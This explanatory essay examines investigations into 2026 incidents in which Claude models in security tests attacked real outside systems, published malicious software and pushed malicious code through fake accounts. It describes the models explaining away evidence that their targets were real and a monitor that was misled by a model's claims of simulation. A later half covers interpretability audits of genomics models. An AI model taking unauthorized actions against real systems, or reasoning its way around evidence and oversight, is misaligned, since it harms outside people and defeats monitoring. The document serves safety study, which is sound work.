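During security tests in 2026, Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organizations, and one model published malicious software that ran on 15 real machines. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) followed a review of 141,006 test runs, which Anthropic conducted with Irregular, the company that had built the test environments. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

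Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and alignment is a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. In Anthropic's account, the models attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Security test networks often contain realistic details, so such details were not clear evidence that a target was real.

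Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and kept going. Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious software, wrote early on that doing so on the real internet would be wrong, but then reasoned its way back to the view that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model, the newest of the three models, stopped when it recognized a real company. Anthropic saw this pattern as consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

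The July account already gave a reason for doubt. In it, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had gone to such lengths to publish the software that a human participant would probably have realized it was no longer just an exercise. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration but announced a deeper analysis.

### What changed the diagnosis

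Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) added a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The misconfiguration had made the incidents possible, but Anthropic now also blamed biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could do harm). Anthropic also said its earlier claims about what the models believed were too strong, because they were based only on what the models had written.

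The two diagnoses require different fixes. A network engineer can close an open connection, but a model that explains away unwelcome evidence may do so in other settings too, and needs different training.

The most striking new evidence came from showing Mythos 5 its own observations again. Anthropic took each tool output from the incident, meaning the text that came back after the model ran a command, and gave it to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 without the preceding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's chain of thought clearly treated incoming evidence as real only three times, or about 1% of the time. It described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. (Three is 1% of roughly 270 actions, and the transcript has more than 1,880, so the percentages presumably cover a subset.)

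Even among the outputs on which the model took a position, it called fewer than 2% real, so the ignored outputs don't explain the gap. But the fresh copies had an easier task, because they were asked directly and hadn't read a prompt saying that there was no internet access. That prompt was legitimate evidence that a sensible agent should have given some weight.

Odds can show how much weight the prompt deserved. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and a real system is twice as likely as a simulated one to produce each output the model sees. After one output, the odds still favor a simulation by about 50 to 1. After seven independent outputs, they are 99 to 128, and the real internet is the better guess. The model saw far more than seven, so on these numbers the prompt doesn't excuse taking the internet for a simulation.

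The calculation depends on the factor of two, which a security professional should judge. If exercise designers could build a perfect copy of the internet, realistic outputs would be equally likely in an exercise and on the real internet, so no number of them would help tell the two apart. Someone who has built test networks would know which services designers usually imitate. Anthropic argues that some of what the model did, such as hunting for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, is unlikely to be part of such an exercise.

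Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the software, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero around the time of publication, even though the model had meanwhile accumulated more evidence that the internet it was using was real. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question described the answer as a private note, compared with 13% normally.

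### Editing the evidence

Anthropic used resampling to find out what the model's actions depended on. The researchers cut a transcript at some point, changed part of what the model had just read, and ran the model many times from there. This is a counterfactual test of an agent, similar to comparing photographs of the same mole with and without ink.

The researchers first added evidence that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, such as genuine-looking certificate details. When they added it just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. At an earlier point, when the model was only exploring, the share in which it acted outside the exercise was between 74% and 89%, whatever the evidence.

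Some stronger messages did change its behaviour:

| What the researchers added | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never published the software by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
| A reminder of which systems were in scope, as the last message | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |
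| No reminder | Never stopped |

These results rule out the simplest version of both diagnoses. Changing what the model wrote about the target from "simulated" to "possibly real" did not change its actions, as it should have if the model was simply acting on a mistaken belief. The plain statement did make a difference, which it should not have if the model was indifferent to harming real systems. The model seems to have needed near-certainty before it would stop, where a careful person would have stopped at a serious doubt. The fading effect of the reminder suggests that momentum also played a part, although models can lose track of instructions for reasons unrelated to bias.

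Resampling also has weaknesses. The model continues a transcript in which it has already done questionable things, and in longer runs another Claude model writes the tool outputs, which may be unconvincing.

Resampling also undermined July's most encouraging observation. When Anthropic reran the research model from the point where it had recognized a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It never backed off when the transcript named a fictitious company instead. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within a hundred actions 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

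Evidence that the target was real made very little difference to what Opus 4.7 did. The model identified its target as a real company in 89% of answers and described its access to the system as authorized in 75%. When Anthropic inserted a registration record showing a long-established business, the rate of action against the company went from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, with most of the remaining activity limited to reading, and a blunt message from the operator lowered it to zero.

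Professional penetration testers, who break into systems at the owner's request, agree in writing beforehand which systems they may attack. Being able to reach a machine doesn't give them permission to attack it. Opus 4.7 reasoned that the company was in scope because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. When asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The designers were partly responsible because their prompts didn't list the systems in scope, but a professional tester without such a list would ask for one.

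### What the activations added

The experiments described so far used only text. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations to see whether the model represented doubts that it didn't write down.

One tool was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in a paragraph of ordinary language. Its output is already a description, so nobody has to name it the way they name a sparse autoencoder's features. The description is supposed to retain enough information to rebuild the activation, but that doesn't guarantee that every statement in it is true, and Anthropic warns that NLAs can confabulate.

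The other tool was the template lens, or T-lens. For a word *w*, it averages the activations that occur just before *w* in a large body of text, which gives a template *m_w*. It then measures how closely a new activation *a* resembles the template. A common measure of resemblance is the cosine,

similarity = (*a* · *m_w*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*m_w*‖).

If *a* = (3, 4), a template of (0, 2) for "perhaps" scores 8/10 = 0.8, and a template of (4, −3) for another word scores 0. A high score for "perhaps" means the network is in a state like the one that usually precedes that word, even if it goes on to write something else.

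Anthropic applied the T-lens to sentences in which Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated. The model had written no words of uncertainty, such as "probably" or "perhaps", in these sentences, but the lens showed such words elevated at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Similarly, NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called it simulated.

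Neither number establishes that the model held a hidden belief. The T-lens difference is 34 extra positions per thousand, and neighbouring positions in a sentence are not independent evidence. The T-lens also can't show what the model was uncertain about. For example, a model that writes about "the simulated payment page" may be unsure whether its next step will work there.

The NLA result lacks an obvious comparison with how often the descriptions include "real" when the environment is simulated. The word is also ambiguous. According to one description, a real payment page had loaded, which could mean that the page belonged to the real company or simply that it worked. An auditor could test this by running the same tool on a well-built simulated exercise, where a model has no reason to represent its target as real. Rahman and colleagues used a similar kind of control for skin classifiers.

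In a related result, the NLAs repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" in 103 of 2,430 answers claiming that the actions were harmless and the environment simulated. Anthropic points out that these descriptions, which sound like admissions, may only summarize the text. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued.

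Anthropic tried to check such a signal in the research model against a comparison group. The signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but continued anyway. It did not appear reliably in the comparison group, where the model acknowledged a real target and stopped. But an answer in which the model stops contains no argument for continuing, so we would expect this result under either reading. The comparison group may also have been small. If it was the 15 remaining answers from the same experiment, an equally frequent signal would be absent from all of them about half the time.

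Anthropic says the evidence from activations is inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggests that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. It trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The new diagnosis doesn't depend on the NLAs or the T-lens. They contribute mainly to the more troubling and still open question of whether the model at some level registered that it was on the real internet.

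### Reasons a security specialist can reject

A second incident allowed another organization to test the same explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately given models internet access during its own security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

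The test set-up was again partly to blame. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in some exercises, the instructions prohibited access to the network that the solution required. The Record quotes AISI as saying that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) dealt with a complication that affects any long task. When a transcript grows too long for a model to process, the model writes a summary and continues from that. Here the summary called real people "personas", so the model could have treated an early mistake as an established fact. The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones and then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the software's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

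Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers asked it separately, with about four clarifications it said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though for some the gap nearly disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

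Järviniemi and colleagues then examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. This was the step that most clearly required knowledge of the field. They compiled 15 types of justification that they considered clearly invalid, each with an explanation. These are four of them, with the share of Mythos 5's answers in which each appeared:

| Reason for thinking the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it fails |
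|---|---|---|
| The project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human developers use such assistants |
| The exercise had to have a reliable solution | 34% | This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution |
| The date was 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |
| The account wasn't on the list of excluded targets | Under 1% | Nobody would list an unrelated stranger |

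An interpretability specialist could spot the circular argument about the solution, and anyone could reject the argument about the date by checking a calendar. A working developer would know that the instruction file is ordinary, but someone who has never worked on a public software project might think it was bait planted for an attacker, as Mythos 5 claimed.

All the invalid reasons the researchers observed supported the conclusion that let the attack continue, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than the other models tested. If Mythos 5 were simply bad at reasoning about software projects, some of its errors should have supported the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore suspect motivated reasoning, which is close to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, but they say they lack the information about training needed to confirm a cause.

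The list has the same weakness as any single expert judgement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they assessed the reasons themselves, but they don't say whether several people did so separately or how often those people agreed. A few entries are arguable. For instance, very low download counts are weak evidence about a project, but specialists might disagree about whether a weak reason is invalid. Two or three security professionals could have rated the reasons without being told which conclusion each had supported, although the conclusion is obvious from many of the reasons.

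### Language models as graders

Most of the percentages in these investigations came from language models, because no team could read everything. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search was worth repeating because the July review, which also relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident.

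Anthropic also used language models to judge whether a passage of reasoning described the environment as simulated, whether an answer acknowledged harm, and whether a rerun contained the harmful action. Anthropic designed these graders and read outputs that they flagged, but couldn't check them all. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in the rates themselves.

Simple algebra shows why. If a grader catches a share *s* of true cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then for a true rate *p* it reports

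*r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Between two conditions, the reported difference is

*r*₁ − *r*₂ = (*s* − *f*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂).

With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.03, a true difference of 40 percentage points shrinks to 35 but keeps its direction. Grading errors distort the rates of rare events more. The same grader would report 3% for something that never happened, and a reported 4% would mean a true rate of a little over 1%. Such errors could therefore distort a finding like the 103 suspicious NLA descriptions in 2,430 answers more than the resampling results.

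The algebra assumes that the grader makes the same errors in both conditions. That can fail if the text that differs between them also influences the grader. Anthropic tested an existing monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. It flagged about half when it was shown the actions without the reasoning. But hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the research model's transcript, the monitor flagged nothing from the actions alone, and it detected the harm only because the model had written about it.

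A security professional reading the same actions would have known what they do to real systems. Professionals could grade a random sample of the graders' decisions, some with the reasoning and some without, to estimate *s* and *f*. Neither investigation reports an error rate of this kind. Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5, which was also one of the models under test, to classify every output, to run the simulated exercises and, in one analysis, to judge whether the evidence pointed to a real maintainer. Nothing suggests that it favoured itself, but if it misunderstood these situations, the mistake could have affected all of these steps.

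### Earlier signs and newer models

Some of this behaviour had appeared before Mythos 5. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and the results of safety tests, including a wide-ranging alignment assessment. In a risk report on the same model, Anthropic wrote that it appeared to be the best-aligned model the company had released, but that it sometimes took concerning actions. In one example from the September assessment, Mythos Preview recklessly used low-level access to running processes to search for users' credentials.

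Judging an action like this requires someone who knows the setting. Administrators have good reasons to inspect running processes, but an intruder would also search them for other people's credentials. Whether the model overstepped depends on what the user asked for and what access that request implied.

Recklessness and biased reasoning don't always go together. In September, Anthropic ran its models through 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, five times each, and a grader scored them from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 and Mythos 5 about 4. Yet the two models had scored about equally on alignment in Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5. Those tests included no security exercise in which signs of simulation and reality were mixed and there was no permitted solution.

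The same test provides some evidence about causes. When training the final version of Mythos 5, Anthropic left out a few environments that teach appropriate limits, partly for fear of making the model lazy. A checkpoint midway through training averaged about 5.2 on the test. Training from that checkpoint with a broader set of such environments lowered the average to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the environments out a mistake, though it has not found a single root cause.

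Newer models did better in simulated versions of the incidents, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the test:

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The columns measure different things, since Anthropic also counted acts such as faking an identity, and its automated auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour. Both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the worst of the three by a wide margin. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' improvement, while AISI can't rule out that those models were cautious because they recognized a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered whether it was being tested in only 2% of runs, and that the newer Claude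 models considered this much more often.

Reading activations could help here, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. The critique *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried this for the later Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript, and a language-model judge scored how far an internal awareness of being tested had shaped the model's choices. The score was 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The critique objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The judge also has to decide whether an internal reading is connected to an action, which was the hardest step to defend in the Mythos 5 analysis.

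### Who did what

Few of the steps in the September assessment needed access to activations. The table infers what each step required from how Anthropic describes it:

| Step | Security knowledge | Access to activations | Language-model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the incidents and their effects | To recognize real systems and judge the damage | No | To search the transcripts |
| Judging outputs in isolation | To know what test networks can imitate | No | Copies of the model made the judgements |
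| Resampling with edited evidence | To write believable edits | No | To classify actions and statements |
| NLAs and the T-lens | To interpret words such as "real" | Yes | Not stated |
| Deciding whether an action was acceptable | To apply the rules on scope and permission | No | In the simulated tests |

Resampling required running the models on edited transcripts and reading their full reasoning, which a security firm could not do with only a transcript.

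The main text of the assessment attributes nearly all of this work to "we". It doesn't say who wrote the edits, who checked the graders or whether a security specialist reviewed the conclusions about what the models should have noticed. The reference list in Järviniemi and colleagues' paper credits the assessment to 22 authors, including Nicholas Carlini, known for security research, and Jack Lindsey, known for interpretability. The team therefore had both kinds of expertise, but the list doesn't show how it used them. Anthropic mentions that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and what the evidence showed, but doesn't describe the disagreements or say whether researchers in different specialties took different sides.

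Irregular's part is a little clearer. Anthropic credits it with collaborating on the July review and says it was also conducting its own investigation. Irregular built the test environments, so it knew best what they were meant to contain. But it also shared responsibility for the open connection, so it was not a neutral judge of how far the set-up was to blame. Anthropic had a similar conflict, but in September it moved towards the explanation that was less flattering to its models.

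METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to transcripts and staff, and was also to review the AISI incident. It had not yet reported when Anthropic and AISI published their findings, so the revised diagnosis rests on Anthropic's own analysis and on AISI's work on a separate incident. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, and warned that models' awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Mythos 5 later performed worst in the investigations that Anthropic and AISI published in September and October, although Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe.

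## When experts do not recognize what a model relies on

In most of the audits described so far, a domain expert could recognize the cue once the auditors had found it. A dermatologist knows what surgical ink is, and a chemist knows where fluorine directs a reaction. But an audit can also find a cue that no one in the field recognizes, and then no expert can say whether the model should rely on it.

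A cue that experts do not recognize has three main explanations. It may be a shortcut that nobody has noticed, such as a difference in how two clinics store blood. It may be an artifact of the interpretability method, in which case the autoencoder or probe produced a pattern that the model doesn't use. Or it may be real knowledge that the field lacks, with the sun damage around actinic keratoses as a mild example.

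Four tests help to separate these explanations:

| Test | If the cue is a shortcut | If it is an artifact of the method | If it is real knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The output changes | The output hardly changes | The output changes |
| Replication by other researchers | The cue reappears | The cue usually disappears | The cue reappears |
| New data from another site | The cue stops predicting, unless both sites share the confound | No clear expectation | The cue still predicts, unless the populations differ |
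| Laboratory or clinical experiment | The expected effect is absent | The expected effect is absent | The expected effect appears |

Interpretability specialists can do the first two tests alone, but these tests can't distinguish a shortcut from real knowledge, because the model uses both. Telling them apart takes new data or an experiment, usually with help from the people who run clinics and laboratories. Even a real cue, such as the link between asthma and lower risk in the pneumonia records, may be unacceptable for a given use.

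### An unexpected signal in a blood test for Alzheimer's

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a candidate biomarker, or measurable sign of disease, found by examining a model. The company Prima Mente had trained the model, Pleiades, on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. Some of the training data came from cell-free DNA, short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on Pleiades' activations to detect Alzheimer's, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease.

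Goodfire expected methylation to be the main signal because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's. Probes could detect both methylation and fragment length in the activations. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated each feature's contribution from the slope of the classifier's output. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, describes Pleiades as analysing changes in methylation. A neurologist who relied on that description would probably have assessed the wrong cue.

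Goodfire next tested fragment length without the network. The researchers calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the Oxford data. They fitted a logistic regression to these 11 and tested it on 25 people from a second group, called OPTIMA. They did the same with the kinds of measure that earlier studies had used:

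| Measures in the regression | AUC on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The regression uses no activations, so the link between length and disease in these samples isn't an artifact of the autoencoder. It is less certain that length predicts better than methylation, because the intervals overlap widely and, with 25 people, a few unusual patients could change the order. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that people adapt to many tasks). That claim is too strong for a result of this size.

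The model could still be relying on a shortcut. White blood cells that burst in the tube release long pieces of DNA, so a delay in processing a sample can change the mix of fragment lengths. If the patients' samples waited longer than the other participants', fragment length would predict the disease without having anything to do with the brain. Goodfire ranked the measures within each person to reduce differences between batches, and it acknowledges that length may reflect how researchers collected the data.

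The second group makes a shortcut less likely, but it may not count as a separate site. OPTIMA is the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing, so the two groups may share some local practices. The regression also failed to detect Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which Goodfire suggests may mean the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. But a difference in handling that affected only the Alzheimer's studies would produce the same result.

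Suppose that before the second test, the model was ten times as likely to be relying on a shortcut as on a real sign of disease. If a shortcut had a 30% chance of passing the test, because the two groups share a confound, and a real sign had a 90% chance, a pass would reduce the odds in favor of a shortcut to 10 × 0.3 to 1 × 0.9, or about 3 to 1, so a shortcut would still be more likely. A stronger test would take blood from patients and healthy people in the same clinics, process every sample on the same schedule and hide the diagnoses from the laboratory staff. Goodfire says that validation in larger groups is under way.

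How familiar the cue looks also depends on the expert's field. Cancer researchers already use the lengths of DNA fragments in blood to look for early tumours. They would also recognize 167 letters, one of the lengths that Goodfire singles out in Pleiades' activations, as the length of DNA wound around one nucleosome (a spool of proteins) plus a short linker. Goodfire's geometric evidence is hard to weigh, because it describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another. Even so, an auditor who had asked only Alzheimer's specialists might have recorded the cue as unknown to science, although cancer researchers were already studying it.

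### Evolutionary distance inside Evo 2

When biologists already know the answer, researchers can check whether their methods recover it, much as they do with control models. In August 2025, Goodfire published an analysis of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model. The distances between the model's activations for different species tracked the evolutionary distances between those species, although nobody had given the model an evolutionary tree. Goodfire could compare the two sets of distances because biologists already had a tree in a public database of bacterial genomes.

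*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) explains the method and describes an attempt to reproduce it. Jake Yukich and at least one other participant in ARENA, an AI safety training programme, did the work in four and a half days on one graphics processor. They ran DNA samples from 2,458 bacterial species through Evo 2 and averaged each species' activations at one layer into a list of 4,096 numbers.

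Straight-line distances between such lists can mislead if the species lie on a curved surface. The ends of a semicircle with a radius of 1 are 2 apart in a straight line but 3.14 apart along the curve. To estimate distances along the surface, the researchers linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path between species through these links. They also trained a projection that reduces the 4,096 numbers to ten while matching the angles between species to their evolutionary distances as closely as possible.

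| Distance compared with the evolutionary tree | Correlation, Goodfire | Correlation, reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of activations | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Path along the curved surface | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Trained projection | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The first row compares rankings, and the other two measure how closely the distances follow a straight line. Squaring the correlation in those two rows gives the share of variation that a straight line accounts for. With the trained projection, this is 96% in Goodfire's analysis and 25% in the reproduction. The same pattern appeared in the reproduction, and some major classes of bacteria separated, but distances that fit the line this loosely would be a poor guide to where a species belongs on the tree.

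Yukich and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap. They took their species from three portions of a public dataset, while Goodfire may have chosen species spread more evenly across the tree. Linking each species to 27 neighbours may work poorly in sparse parts of the tree, and an earlier run with fewer species looked a little cleaner. Goodfire also did not specify some choices, including the exact species and the training settings for the projection.

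They also point out that the two scores for the projection aren't directly comparable. Goodfire tested its projection on whole branches of the tree left out of training, while they tested theirs on the same species used to train it. This makes the gap more puzzling, because scores on training data are usually higher.

Another possible cause is that too little DNA was sampled. They describe sampling about 5% of each genome in stretches of 4,000 letters, but also mention five samples per genome. Bacterial genomes usually have several million letters, so five stretches would cover well under 1% of a genome, and the averages would be noisy.

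CAIRN Institute's *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (2026) separately tested features from Goodfire's autoencoder for Evo 2 on plants and mammals. The features separated plant from animal DNA perfectly (AUC 1.000) and human from mouse DNA fairly well (0.774). They distinguished the start of a gene from the gene itself in the plant *Arabidopsis* (0.889) but not in mice (0.500), so anyone who tested only that plant would have overestimated them. They also didn't distinguish regulators that switch a gene on from those that switch it off (0.506), though that comparison had only 50 genes of each kind and could have missed a weak signal.

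Both outside tests make it less likely that the evolutionary pattern is an artifact of Goodfire's code, but neither shows that Evo 2 has learned anything about evolution. Related species tend to use similar proportions of the four DNA letters and similar short sequences, and tracking these would help a model predict the next letter. To test whether these similarities explain the pattern, researchers could count the short sequences in each genome and see how well the differences in those counts match the tree. They could also repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of Evo 2. When SynFlowNet was checked this way, the untrained model reproduced most of the apparent chemical knowledge. The reproduction includes neither comparison.

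Evo 2 may also encode evolutionary distance without using it. Arcadia Science's *MSA-based pLMs encode evolutionary distance but don’t reliably exploit it* reports this for MSA Pairformer, a model that reads sets of related protein sequences. To test this in Evo 2, a researcher could remove the ten-dimensional projection from the activations and check whether the model gets worse at predicting DNA.

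### Disease-causing variants and the Mayo Clinic

Goodfire announced a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic, a large American medical centre, to search genomics models for patterns "beyond current human understanding", such as new biomarkers. Goodfire also hoped to identify spurious correlations and reduce bias. According to the announcement, Mayo has a financial interest in the technology.

The main published result is narrower and comes from *EVEE*, in which Pearce, Dooms and colleagues used Evo 2 to predict which genetic variants cause disease. Many patients have a variant that doctors can't classify. About 2 million of the 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public database, are of uncertain significance. The researchers ran the normal and altered DNA through Evo 2 and trained a probe on the difference in activations.

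The probe uses covariances, which measure which activations tend to occur together. Suppose two features each have the values 1, 1, 0, 0 along a stretch of DNA. Both average 0.5, and both still would if the second feature's values were 0, 0, 1, 1. But the covariance, which is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, would change from 0.25 to −0.25. Covariance therefore preserves information that averaging loses, such as whether a motif occurs inside a particular structure.

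On 839,000 ClinVar variants that change a single letter, the probe had an AUC of 0.997. It reached 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although it had not been trained on any. These figures combine easy and hard decisions. Suppose 90% of harmful variants cut a protein short and 90% of harmless ones leave it unchanged. A classifier that used only this difference would have an AUC of 0.90 without distinguishing any two variants of the same type. Pearce and colleagues report that their probe also outperforms other methods within the different types, so it has learned more than the difference between types.

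The comparison was closer on an earlier, smaller benchmark. It used variants that change one building block of a protein and tested each probe on genes it hadn't trained on. Goodfire notes that two existing predictors, AlphaMissense (0.963) and REVEL (0.949), beat every newly trained probe on this benchmark.

ClinVar's labels are also an imperfect standard, because the specialists who classify variants may consider the output of prediction software. Laboratory measurements avoid this problem. Pearce and colleagues report that the probe also works on data from deep mutational scanning, in which researchers make many mutations in a gene and measure their effects. These data cover four genes, including the cancer gene BRCA1, and come closest to an experimental test of all the evidence from Goodfire's collaborations.

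To explain why a variant was predicted to be harmful, the researchers trained further probes for known biological features, such as the sites where a cell cuts and joins its genetic messages. They measured how much each variant shifted these probes' outputs and had a language model write an explanation from the results. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* reports that a language model graded the explanations for 154 well-established variants at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the probes. The paper reports no grading by clinicians and says the explanations still need expert review.

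These probes can find only mechanisms that biologists have already named, as Goodfire acknowledges, so they can't fulfil the announced aim of finding patterns that nobody yet understands. The three collaborations differ in how far they have got:

| Partner | Stated aim | Published result | What the result was checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc Institute | See how Evo 2 represents DNA | Features for known concepts, and the evolutionary pattern | Biologists' existing annotations and tree |
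| Prima Mente | Choose biomarkers worth testing | Fragment length as a sign of Alzheimer's | Diagnoses in a second group of 25 people |
| Mayo Clinic | Find new biomarkers and spurious correlations | Predictions and explanations for known variants | Clinical labels and laboratory data for the predictions, a language model's grades for the explanations |

Goodfire does not say what Mayo's clinicians contributed to the variant study or whether they reviewed any individual predictions. There is also little outside evidence. *Beyond the Black Box* tested Evo 2's own scores on variants of one gene, ACVRL1, and found them worse than specialized predictors. On 39 variants, Evo 2 had an AUC of 0.708 and AlphaMissense 0.935. But those scores measure how unlikely the altered DNA is according to Evo 2, so the test is only weak evidence about a probe trained on the model's activations.

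The public dataset, *EVEE* (2026), makes a fairer test possible. It contains predictions for 4,252,870 variants as of April 2026. As geneticists gather new evidence and reclassify uncertain variants, anyone can check whether the earlier predictions were right. The test should exclude variants that geneticists reclassified using these predictions.

### Whether studying a model can teach anything about the world

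Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) object in *From Observation to Insight* that interpretability explains the model, not the world. A model can predict well without representing the mechanism behind what it predicts, and then even a perfect account of its internals won't reveal that mechanism. They cite a network that accurately predicted the paths of planets but, according to probes, had not learned Newton's laws. They also cite models of single-cell gene activity whose attention patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others.

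They accept that interpretability has recovered real biology, such as binding sites in protein models. But biologists could check those concepts because they already knew them. No such check exists for an unfamiliar feature, and the planetary network shows that good predictions are a poor substitute for one.

This objection barely weakens an audit's account of what a model relies on, because that account is about the model. If the planetary network uses rules of thumb that fail outside its training data, an auditor needs to know that. The objection matters when someone treats the cue as a discovery or assumes it is valid because the model is accurate.

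Defenders of the approach can reply that a model only has to suggest hypotheses worth testing. Goodfire says that Prima Mente wanted help deciding which of thousands of possible biomarkers to test in the laboratory. Suppose 1% of 2,000 candidates are real and a laboratory can test 20. If it chose them at random, it would have only about a one in five chance of finding a real one. If a tenth of the candidates on a 20-entry shortlist from the model were real, the laboratory would find two, so the shortlist would be useful even if the other 18 were shortcuts.

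This reply is sound, but it depends on the shortlist being better than chance, or better than a list drawn up by experts. One promising biomarker can't establish that. Researchers would need to run the same tests on candidates from the model, from experts and from a random draw, and publish the failures too.

### What to record when the question stays open

An auditor often has to report before anyone has run the decisive experiment. The entry for an unrecognized cue should then include:

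- **The measurement, separate from its interpretation.** "Nine features correlated with fragment length" is safer than "a fragment-length biomarker".
- **Who failed to recognize the cue**, what their specialties were and what they saw.
- **The result of each of the four tests**, with the sample size and uncertainty, or a note that nobody has done the test.
- **How well the model works without the cue.** If it loses little accuracy, the developer may be able to remove the cue instead of waiting for an explanation.
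- **Where the cue has held up**, including the clinics, equipment and patients involved, since the evidence covers use only under similar conditions.
- **What result would settle the question**, and who could obtain it.

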